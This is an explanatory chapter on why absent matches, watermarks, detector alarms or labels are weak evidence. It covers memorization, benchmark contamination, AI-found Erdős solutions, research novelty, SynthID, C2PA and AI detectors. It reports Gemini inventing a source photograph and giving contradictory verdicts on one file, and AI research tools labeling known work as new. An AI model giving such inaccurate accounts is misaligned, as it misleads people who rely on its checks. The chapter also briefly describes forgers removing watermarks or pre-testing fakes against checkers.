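For a model to have even a one-in-a-thousand chance of reproducing a 50-token passage, the tokens need an average probability of about 87%, since 0.87⁵⁰ is roughly 0.001. Models rarely assign probabilities that high to 50 tokens in a row unless they have memorized them. Cooper and colleagues therefore counted a passage as extractable if the model's chance of reproducing it was at least one in a thousand. The table gives the results for OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data.

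| What counts as reproducing the passage | Looking only at the likeliest continuation | Counting all continuations the search found |
|---|---|---|
| An exact match | 0.61% | 1.42% |
| A match within five edits | 1.62% | 2.57% |

Looking for exact copies in the most likely continuation would find fewer than a quarter of the passages that the most thorough method found. The near-copies were not coincidences, because the rates stayed close to zero for 5,000 Wikipedia passages newer than the training data.

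Some passages would never trigger an exact-match filter. When Llama 2 70B continued passages from *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 of them were extractable only if near-copies counted. For 1,289 of these, the model had no chance of producing the exact text under the settings used. The model had a 78% chance of producing one near-copy that differed from the book only in the spacing around a dash.

Testers can also miss a near-copy by stopping too soon. If each output has a 1% chance of being a near-copy, a sample of 20 will contain none 82% of the time. Testers would need about 300 outputs to bring the chance of seeing none below 5%.

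The same problem affects tests of whether a model trained on a particular text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) warns that failing to extract a passage is not evidence that it was missing from the training data, though strictly it is very weak evidence. If a test extracts 2.57% of training passages and almost no others, a failure favors "not in the training data" by only about 1.03 to 1.

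Code can copy the logic of the original while sharing little of its text. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) gave four open models the openings of functions (short, self-contained pieces of a program) from the models' training data and had each model write the rest. A coding agent then ran the original and the model's version on the same ten or so inputs. The researchers counted the logic as memorized if at least 80% of the results agreed, the wording was not close, and an earlier version of the model, not yet trained on that data, failed to match the original.

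OLMo-3-32B, the largest model tested, reproduced the logic of 1.0% to 3.4% of the functions in this way, depending on the dataset and programming language. In one example, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model restructured the code completely, but 80% of the results matched the original's, compared with none for its earlier version. Text comparison missed 92.2% of the functions that the agent flagged.

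The earlier version is an important control because people and models can reach the same solution independently. Before training on the functions, OLMo-3-32B matched the behavior of up to 6.3% of them. The control is imperfect because the later version also trained on other material and may have become better at programming in general.

In one set of Python functions, 1.97% of the model's versions behaved like the originals. When the cutoff was set to wrongly flag 1% of the other versions, text comparison caught between 26% and 29% of the matches, and the best language model judge caught 68%. If text comparison finds nothing, the chance that a version behaves like the original therefore falls only from 2.0% to about 1.5%. If the judge finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.6%.

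Filters for exact copies are still worth having. Ippolito and colleagues call them "necessary but not sufficient", and exact copying is the easiest kind to prove. Looking up a run of words takes almost no time, while the coding agent needed two to five minutes per function. A stricter filter would block more honest work, because short runs of words include common phrases and many programmers solve the same routine problem in the same way. A company can fairly say that its filter blocks long exact matches, but not that everything the filter lets through is original.

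### Test questions in the training data

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. If a model's training data included the questions, a problem known as *contamination*, the model may have memorized the answers. The usual check is to search for wording that the questions share with the training data. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

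When the check finds nothing, that does not show that the model got its answers by reasoning. That conclusion depends on two assumptions, either of which can be false: that a question with no matching text was not in the training data, and that the model must have worked out the answer to any question that wasn't there.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, showed that the overlap check can fail badly. They had a language model reword the questions of three benchmarks until the check no longer flagged them. In a school math problem, for example, ducks that "lay" 16 eggs a day became ducks that "produce" 16. They then trained fairly small models on the reworded questions and tested them on the original ones.

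| Benchmark | Model | Score before | Score after training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8% | 85.9% |
| GSM-8K (school math) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7% | 95.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0% | 81.1% |

GPT-4, then a leading model, scored 67.0% on HumanEval. Someone who saw only the scores and the clean overlap check might have concluded that CodeLlama was better at programming.

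This was an extreme test, because the models went through the reworded MMLU questions 16 times. But Yang and colleagues also found reworded questions in real training data. A dataset of programming exercises written by one of OpenAI's models contained versions of 12.8% of the HumanEval problems. A generator can therefore add reworded test questions to training data without anyone intending it.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for such duplicates in the published training data of Olmo 3. They searched 1% of the data from the main stage of training and all of it from later stages. They used software to find the texts closest in meaning to each test question, then had a language model judge whether those texts posed the same task or supplied the key idea. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the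 problems in CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

They then ran several developers' published screening methods on the duplicates they had confirmed.

| Screening method | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 characters in common (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13 words in common (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
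| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All the methods tested, combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

As a rough example, suppose that 76% of the questions on a test have a duplicate in the training data, and that a check flags 6.5% of the duplicated questions and no others. An unflagged question then has about a 75% chance of having a duplicate, almost the same as before the check, so a clean result here is very weak evidence that a question is new.

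The 100% figure for MBPP is less bad than it sounds. One MBPP exercise is to flatten a nested list, a routine task that many programmers have written code for. A model that learned to do this from hundreds of examples has learned something useful, even if its score is weak evidence of how well it handles unfamiliar problems.

The second step, from "not in the training data" to "worked out", fails because training on some of a benchmark's questions can also raise a model's accuracy on the rest. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, and its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. It did not improve on a related benchmark, which suggests that it had learned the style of MuSR questions more than it had learned to reason. That comparison is weak, however, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related benchmark,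 where guessing would give about 24%.

Scores on unseen MuSR questions rose by 10 to 11 points even when duplicates made up only four in every 10,000 training items, the rate that Spiesberger and colleagues estimated for real data. But they found no duplicates of MuSR itself in the data they searched. The experiment therefore shows that duplicates can raise scores, but not that any published MuSR score is too high.

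Checks for shared wording are still common, and some descriptions overstate what they show. *FLUX* (2026) compared about 62 million documents for a training dataset with nine benchmarks, found 243 that overlapped, and says that excluding them ensured "contamination-free inputs". A count this low could mean that the documents were clean, or that the check missed most of the duplicates because they used different words.

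*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026), a study of how to choose training text, is more careful. The researchers removed all training text that shared 13 words in a row with a benchmark and trained new models from scratch. Separately, they recalculated the scores without the overlapping questions. This is good evidence that exact copies did not cause the improvement. But the paper also says that a model trained on data with no overlap "cannot have memorized the items it is scored on", which is true only of the exact wording. Reworded questions could still explain the improvement if the method for choosing text happened to pick more of them.

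The best argument for these checks is that exact copies still get into training data by mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the questions from the logic benchmark ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's training data. The Olmo team has since fixed the error. A match in a model's output can be just as informative. Meeus and colleagues mention that OpenAI retracted SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, after finding that leading models reproduced its reference solutions almost word for word.

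Matches need checking too. Yang and colleagues describe two different algebra questions that an overlap check treated as the same because both offered the choices "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True".

Writing new questions after a model has finished training avoids much of the problem, and Yang and colleagues recommended exams that developers use only once. Another approach is to ask questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 mathematical problems that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%, or about two problems. The training data cannot contain the answers as long as the problems really are open.

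### Solutions that were already in print

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. Each has a status such as "open" or "solved". In practice, "open" has meant roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched online for a published solution and found none.

In October 2025 the mathematician Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the open problems. "It just told me there was a reference," he told Scientific American. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

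Sellke accurately announced that the ten problems had been "listed as open". eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, turned this into a claim that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper with a solution, and Weil deleted his post.

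Weil's post treated an incomplete list as complete, just as the models treated a conference digest as a full index. Some of the criticism was also inaccurate. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had taken answers from the internet and "regurgitated them as its own". But by Sawhney's account, the model's output had identified an earlier paper as containing the answer. The model had done a good literature search, and a person then described the result as a discovery.

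Solutions had gone unnoticed before AI was involved. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on Bloom's site changed from "open" to "solved", and Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. After October 2025, AI tools helped change the status of about 100 more, mostly by searching the literature, according to a page that the mathematician Terence Tao started.

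A list of open problems can mislead people about what an AI has achieved even if only a few of the problems have forgotten solutions, because those are the ones the AI is most likely to solve. Suppose 50 of 650 problems listed as open have a forgotten solution. A model correctly answers 60% of these, since the solution may be in its training data or easy to look up, but only 2% of the 600 that are really open. It then produces 30 old solutions and 12 new ones, so 71% of its correct answers are not new, even though only 8% of the problems had a forgotten solution.

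A further literature search helps, but it may not be enough. If it finds 80% of the forgotten solutions, six old ones remain among 18 apparent discoveries, so a third of them are not new. If the model gets better at mathematics and can solve 20% of the really open problems, it produces 120 new solutions, and only six of the 126 that survive the search are old. Finding nothing in the search is then much stronger evidence that a solution is new, although the search and the literature are the same.

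### Research ideas with no cited source

Forgotten solutions are easier to recognize than borrowed ideas, because a theorem states exactly what its author proved. A research proposal can borrow a method from an earlier paper but describe it in different terms, so a search for the new terms finds nothing.

Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled each of 50 research documents written by language models. In earlier studies, experts had instead rated how novel such ideas seemed. The 13 experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an earlier method step by step or borrowed significantly from existing work. These documents did not acknowledge their sources, and plagiarism detectors failed to catch them.

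The instructions probably explain part of the difference from earlier, more favorable ratings. An expert who rates novelty may give a high score because nothing similar comes to mind, while an expert told to look for sources will find more of them. But people who look hard for similarities may also see borrowing where two researchers had the same idea independently, so the fairest comparison would have experts look for sources in human proposals too. The sample is also small, so with 12 of 50 documents flagged, the true share could plausibly be between about 14% and 37%.

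Some AI systems check the novelty of their own work. In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana announced its "AI Scientist", which it said could automate the whole research process and write a paper for about $15. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tested the system and found that its literature search often led it to label established methods as new. It also notes that the system's most positive reviewers had not tried it and relied on Sakana's own information. Paying an expert to search the literature for an afternoon would cost many times more than generating the paper, so users have a strong incentive to accept the system's verdict.

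Novelty searches are worth doing because they have no good substitute. Nobody can prove directly that an idea has never appeared before, but a search that finds an earlier source shows that the idea is not new. AI has also improved these searches, as the Erdős problems show, because a language model can recognize a result that an older paper states in different terms. Researchers could improve them further by searching for the method as well as the result, and by asking a specialist where to look.

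### New results, and who gets credit for them

By 2026, AI systems were making real discoveries, and the best evidence of this often came from people who knew the subject. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* describes how Price typed an Erdős problem into ChatGPT. The mathematician Jared Lichtman had proved a related Erdős conjecture in his doctoral thesis, but got stuck when he tried to prove this one. He would probably have known of any published solution, so his failure to find one is much stronger evidence that none existed than an "open" label on a website.

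The problem is number 1196 on Bloom's site. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports that the model took about 80 minutes. Tao wrote that the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes, which are random processes whose next step depends only on their current state. His comment is evidence that the *method* was new, which a search for earlier solutions could not have shown.

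Some results are so famous that nobody needs to search for an earlier proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a researcher named Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and that he had found it with Claude and released it in Lean. Any earlier proof would have been worldwide news, so Goldberg's argument from silence is about as strong here as it can be.

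Not having heard of an earlier solution is much weaker evidence that a result is new when the result is one of a large batch of less famous ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, from about 4,000 problems that an internal model had attempted. The manuscripts listed OpenAI as the author and named no people, and about half were unverified at release. If one of these problems had already been solved, a reader couldn't count on having heard of the solution.

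A new theorem may rest on old ideas. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) sorts the central methods in the release into new ones and combinations of known ones. The methods it counts as new include the one behind a result on how many electrons an atom can hold. According to the paper, a construction that makes a flowing liquid act as a computer combines three existing techniques. Combining known techniques can be excellent mathematics, but the people who invented them should get credit.

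This became an issue with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind the forces between elementary particles, exists as a well-defined mathematical object in four dimensions. Five outside experts, led by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof and published their conclusions in November 2026.

Lean had already checked OpenAI's proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that the hard question was whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced. In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues had said that they were comparing the definitions in the Lean proof with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed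 them.

But the committee also found that the earlier work the construction builds on was "not properly credited". The computer check could not have revealed this, because Lean checks whether each step follows from the ones before it, not where the step came from. A search for an earlier proof would also have missed it. The theorem was new, so the search would rightly have found nothing. To check the credit, someone has to trace the source of each important idea in the argument.

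A similar dispute followed OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Critics questioned who deserved credit and whether the formal statement in Lean matched the informal one. The proof covered a version of the equations with an outside force, which mathematicians expected to be much easier than the prize problem. The claim "AI solves Navier–Stokes" would therefore have been misleading even if the proof was correct and had not been published before.

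The Yang–Mills committee caused controversy by holding back OpenAI's material while it checked correctness and credit. It still recommends a short, fixed delay for work that a group like this reviews, so that readers get the proof together with an account of what it establishes. But the committee thinks physicists should decide on such a policy openly, and says it will not delay any more releases until they have. On November 25 it published the rest of OpenAI's material, marked each item as unassessed and listed the problems it already knew about.

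## Does the absence of a watermark, label or detector warning show that something is genuine?

An invented photograph has no original for a search to find, but it may carry traces of the program that made it. Newer tools look for those traces, or for a record of where the picture came from. They can catch fakes that have no earlier copy, as Google's watermark check did with the picture of Merz and Epstein, but each of them can also miss a fake.

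### Marks, records and traces

A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that a generator adds to its output. Google's version, SynthID, changes a picture too slightly for anyone to see, but dedicated software can detect it. Novak (2026) reports in *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* that the mark survives cropping and ordinary photo editing. PPC Land reports that by May 2026 more than 100 billion images and videos carried it. That summer the fact-checkers at Snopes found the mark in a picture that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The Next Web reports in *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* that the mark had survived screenshots on several platforms.

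A different approach is to record *provenance*, which is positive evidence of where a file came from. C2PA, an industry standard named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, stores this evidence in the file. A camera or an editing program records when and how it made the picture, calculates a short code from the image data, and signs the record with a digital certificate. *Origin Lens* (Loth, Conceicao Rosario and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app that checks such records by tracing the certificate back to a trusted issuer and calculating the code again. If the new code differs from the signed one, someone has changed the image since the signing. Google's Pixel 10 phones attach a record to every photo taken with the built-in camera app, 9to5Google reports.

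*AI detectors* work even if the generator doesn't mark its output. Developers train them on many real and generated examples to detect statistical differences between the two, such as fine regularities in pixels or word choice.

| Tool | What it looks for | What a find suggests | Why it may find nothing in a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark check | A hidden mark | A participating generator made or edited the item | The generator adds no mark, or someone removed it |
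| C2PA check | A signed record | The item has the origin that the record states | The fake never had a record, or lost it |
| AI detector | Statistical traces | The item resembles generated examples | The generator is unfamiliar, the edit is small, or reposting has blurred the traces |

A valid C2PA record can count in a picture's favor because it may show that the picture came from a camera. How much a missing record counts against a picture depends on what share of genuine pictures have one. Suppose that 5% of genuine photographs online still carry a camera's record and no fakes do. A fake is then only about 1.05 times as likely as a genuine photograph to lack a record. If 90% of genuine photographs carried one, a fake would be 10 times as likely to lack it, and a missing record would be a much stronger warning.

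That day may be far off, because records are easy to lose. Loth and colleagues note that people can strip the record when they repost a picture, and that a screenshot produces a new file without it. Their app shows green only for a valid record from a trusted issuer, and orange when there is no record. Orange is a sensible choice, since green would suggest the picture was genuine and red that it was fake. But orange also covers expired certificates and files the app cannot read, so users can't tell from the color alone whether the check found no record or failed.

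Even a green result doesn't prove that what a picture shows is real. Someone could use a Pixel phone to photograph a fake on a computer screen, and the phone would sign the photograph correctly.

### What a clean watermark check is worth

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 300 of every 1,000 pictures people check are AI-generated and the other 700 are genuine. A watermark check finds the mark in 95% of marked pictures and wrongly reports a mark in 1% of unmarked pictures.

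If 60% of the AI pictures come from generators that add the mark, 180 of them are marked and 120 are not. The check finds 171 of the marked ones and wrongly reports a mark in about one of the unmarked ones, so about 128 AI pictures get a clean result. 693 of the genuine pictures also get a clean result. The chance that a picture with a clean result is AI-generated is therefore 128 out of 821, or about 16%.

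| AI pictures from participating generators | AI pictures with a clean result | Genuine pictures with a clean result | Chance of AI after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 15 | 693 | 2% |
| 60% | 128 | 693 | 16% |
| 10% | 269 | 693 | 28% |
| 0% | 297 | 693 | 30% |

The software is the same in every row. The share of participating generators replaces the share of copied fakes in the formula used for image searches. If only 10% of AI pictures could carry the mark, a clean result would lower the chance that a picture is AI-generated only slightly, from 30% to 28%. Finding the mark is strong evidence at either participation rate. About 96% of flagged pictures are AI-generated at 60% participation, and about 82% at 10%.

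A base rate of 30% may be roughly right for people who check suspicious material for a living. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) reports that AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything the British charity checks. With a base rate of 25% and 60% participation, an item with a clean result would still have about a 13% chance of being AI-generated. Both the base rate and that chance would be much lower among pictures that nobody has reason to doubt.

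As with image searches, the first column should give the share among pictures made to deceive *this* viewer, which may be far below the share among all AI pictures. Most of the 100 billion marked items are presumably birthday cards, product pictures and jokes, whose makers have no reason to avoid a watermark. A forger can choose a generator that adds no mark, or run one on his own computer. He can also try to remove the mark. EBU Spotlight, a European Broadcasting Union site, points out that internet users have built tools that they say can do this. If 90% of all AI pictures carried the mark but only 10% of deceptive ones did, the table's third row would apply.

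A forger can also run a picture through a public checker and post it only if the check finds no mark. If every forger did this, every fake in circulation would pass, so a clean result would be no evidence that a picture wasn't a fake, even if most AI pictures still carried marks.

Some forgers are less careful. The pictures of McConnell, Merz and von der Leyen all carried Google's mark, although their makers could easily have used another tool. These cases show that watermark checks catch some widely shared fakes, but not what proportion, because fact-checkers can't count the fakes that never had a mark. A clean result is probably stronger evidence that a hastily made meme is not AI-generated than that a document in a lawsuit is genuine.

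### Google's public checker

On October 7, 2026, Google opened its SynthID checker to everyone at SynthID.com. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, presented it as a way to identify content made with AI tools from Google or its industry partners. It covers marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that Apple is to follow "soon".

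Until then, people had to know which company's checker to ask. Simons explains that Google's chatbot Gemini can detect only marks from Google's tools, and that OpenAI's verification page detects only OpenAI's. Gemini could therefore miss the SynthID mark in a ChatGPT picture. The new site solves this problem, but its coverage is still hard to judge from outside. In July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) also named ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, as a partner, but neither Simons nor Novak lists it among the companies whose marks the site detects.

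Novak tested the site with a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton with Grimace, the McDonald's mascot. The picture came from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company, which is not a partner. The site reported that it had detected no SynthID watermark and that it was "unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner". It added that another organization's AI might have made the picture, or that a partner's AI might have made it before the partner adopted the watermark.

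This wording is accurate because it restricts the conclusion to the partners and mentions the two main gaps in coverage. The time limit matters because OpenAI adopted the mark only in 2026, so pictures made with ChatGPT in 2025 lack it. But a person who uploads a picture usually wants to know whether it is real, and the answer concerns something much narrower. Novak expects many people to see no watermark and think the picture is real.

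Gemini's answers are harder to interpret than the site's. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* explains that when someone uploads a picture and asks about it, Gemini checks for the watermark and also uses "its own reasoning". A reader may not be able to tell which parts of the answer come from the watermark check. Novak also made a version of the golf course picture with Google's own tools and uploaded it to Gemini. Gemini correctly reported that the image was artificial, but added that someone had inserted Grimace into a real photograph of Trump and Paxton from March 2024. Novak could find no such photograph, and the link Gemini gave as its source led to a picture of the two men shaking hands. Someone who trusted the whole answer would have concluded that the golf course meeting was real.

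The same file can also get different answers. In January 2026 The Intercept (2026) checked a doctored photograph from the White House's X account three times in Gemini. The first answer was that someone had edited it with Google's AI, the second that it was authentic, and the third that it did not come from Google's AI. Schenk (2026), in *Warning*, found similar contradictions for a video during a Lead Stories fact-check, and reported that Gemini appeared to mix up results within one chat. If a chatbot repeats an earlier file's result, it has in effect not checked the new file, but the answer looks normal.

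Checks can also raise false alarms. On October 21, Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they were not. Google updated the detector after the investigation. Five cases do not give a false-positive rate, because nobody knows how many genuine pictures the detector would have cleared. The denials could also be wrong, since an assistant may have edited a photo with an AI tool without telling anyone. Still, the cases are a reason to doubt Simons's statement that a SynthID mark "almost guarantees" that AI generated a file. If developers reduce false alarms by requiring a stronger signal before reporting a mark, the check will also miss more real marks, which makes a clean result less reassuring.

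A check can still fail when the company that made the AI tool participates in it. Novak mentions a Reuters investigation that found Meta's detector sometimes missed pictures from Meta's own AI tools, including some that had been cropped.

### How much do AI detectors miss?

AI detectors don't depend on watermarks, so they can be used on pictures that have none. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 detectors on pictures that had circulated online, mostly in connection with news events. The set had 600 pictures that AI had made or edited and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. People confirmed each AI picture from evidence such as an admission by its maker, a published investigation or the original photograph. Nobody chose the pictures with a detector, which would have favored ones that detectors can catch.

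The table shows seven of the 24. The last column is calculated from the other two, using the 30% base rate from the watermark example.

| Detector | AI pictures flagged | Genuine photographs flagged | Chance of AI if the detector raises no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0% | 1.6% | 15% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3% | 3.1% | 16% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.5% | 1.7% | 21% |
| B-Free | 36.3% | 3.1% | 22% |
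| FakeVLM | 66.5% | 49.5% | 22% |
| PE-518 | 22.8% | 1.7% | 25% |
| PGC | 15.5% | 14.6% | 30% |

Gemini, Kimi and GPT are general-purpose models that can process pictures, while the other four are specialized detectors. An all-clear from Gemini, the best of the 24 overall, would halve the chance of a fake, which is useful but still leaves about one chance in seven. FakeVLM caught the most AI pictures but flagged half of the real photographs, so its all-clear would lower the chance of a fake no more than B-Free's. An all-clear from PGC would barely change that chance.

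Earlier tests would have given a much better impression. Yu and colleagues' own detector, PE-518, had an average *balanced accuracy* of 95% on eight older test sets, but scored 60.6% on the circulating pictures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of AI pictures that a detector flags and the share of genuine ones that it accepts, so guessing would score 50%. The drop is another example of the spectrum effect, because many of the older sets contain pictures straight from a generator or from people who openly share AI art. Those are probably easier to recognize than a fake news photograph that people have compressed and reposted many times.

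A second detector helps less than one might expect, because detectors often miss the same pictures. For 222 of the 600 AI pictures (37%), at least three quarters of the 24 detectors accepted the picture as genuine. The ten detectors that work only from visual traces all missed the same 94 pictures, compared with about 23 if their errors had been independent. Gemini caught 45 of those 94.

General-purpose models do better partly because they use more than the pixels. Kimi rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the real sign had survived the wildfire. The models also use captions and visible logos, which a forger can cut off. The test included 126 posts in two versions, one whole and one cropped to show only the picture. GPT-5.6 Sol flagged 62% of the whole posts but only 34% of the cropped pictures. It rejected one post about a train because of the logo of Sora, OpenAI's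 video generator, but accepted the same scene as plausible news footage once the logo was gone.

Small edits are the hardest to detect. Yu and colleagues had the original photographs for 20 edited pictures, and in 17 of these pairs most detectors accepted both versions as genuine. In one case, someone had submitted a photograph of a storefront as evidence that a fire hazard was gone, after editing out two parked vehicles. None of the 24 detectors correctly told the edited version from the original. Almost all of the edited picture was a real photograph, but a detector that accepted it missed the change that made it false evidence.

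The test probably isn't typical of everything online, because it includes only documented fakes. Some of the models may also have seen the pictures before, along with articles exposing them, which would inflate their scores. Full Fact saw something similar when it asked chatbots about false claims that were circulating. Most said that an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight was real. In some cases chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. A detector that depends on published fact-checks will do worst in the first hours after a fake appears, when people most need it.

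### Wired and Margaux Blanchard

Editors have had the same problem with text. In May 2025 Wired published an article under the name Margaux Blanchard about couples who held their weddings in online games. The magazine later explained in *How WIRED Got Rolled by an AI Freelancer* (2025) that, after publication, the writer could not supply the details its payment system required and insisted on PayPal or a check. An editor became suspicious and ran the article through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably written by a person.

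If the editors had stopped there, the article might have stayed online. Instead they looked more closely at the details, wrote to the author again, concluded that AI had fabricated the story, and retracted it. Wired also admitted that it had not fact-checked the article properly before publishing.

The two clear results were weak evidence here, for the same reasons as with pictures. Both detectors may have missed the same kinds of AI text, and a freelancer who sells such text has a strong incentive to use wording that passes. The editors also needed to know whether the couples in the story were real, since they could have been invented even if a person had written every word.

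Checking whether a story's subject exists worked better. In August 2025, the trade magazine Press Gazette reported that "Blanchard" had offered another editor, Jacob Furedi, a story about a secretive former mining town in Colorado. Furedi could find no trace of the town, which was strong evidence against the story even without an AI detector.

### Do labels on some items make the rest look real?

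People who never use a checker still see its results when a platform labels some posts and not others. Such labels will become more common in Europe, where the EU's AI Act requires the makers of AI generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. Google signed the related code of practice in July 2026. If people take a missing label to mean that someone has checked the item, labeling some fakes could make the unlabeled ones more convincing.

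Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) tested this with news headlines in *The Implied Truth Effect*. In their first experiment, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of true and false headlines. Some saw no warnings, while others saw warnings on some of the false headlines. The warnings made people believe those headlines less, but people who saw warnings also rated the headlines without them as slightly more accurate than the no-warning group did.

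In a second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines carried warnings, they chose 29.8% of the false ones. When some false headlines carried warnings, they chose 16.1% of those but 36.2% of the false headlines without warnings.

Trusting a headline more because it has no warning label can be reasonable. Suppose that half of all headlines are false and that fact-checkers label 40% of the false ones and none of the true ones. A headline without a label then has a 37.5% chance of being false, so readers are right to trust it more than they would if there were no labels at all. But if fact-checkers label only 2% of the false ones, the chance is 49.5%, and the missing label should barely affect readers' trust. Readers go wrong when they overestimate how much the fact-checkers have covered, and few platforms tell them how much that is.

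The second experiment also tested a remedy, which was to add labels confirming some of the true headlines. The effect then disappeared and slightly reversed, and people were willing to share 26.9% of the false headlines that had no label. The confirmations apparently made it clear that nobody had checked the unlabeled headlines. Signed camera records could do the same for photographs if enough genuine pictures carried them.

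Not every experiment has found the effect. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton and colleagues (2020) labelled some headlines "Disputed" or "Rated false" and found no change in how accurate people considered the unlabelled ones. Their experiment had fewer participants, and the effect in the larger one was small, so they may have missed it.

Labels for AI pictures raise a further problem, because a real photograph can accompany a false claim. In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed claims with pictures, some of them AI-generated, to more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe. Labels on the AI pictures made false claims less credible, as intended, but also made true claims less credible. Labeling the AI pictures also made false claims more credible when they came with unlabeled photographs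 taken by people. The missing labels correctly indicated that AI had not made these photographs, but people seem to have taken them as support for the captions, which nobody had checked.
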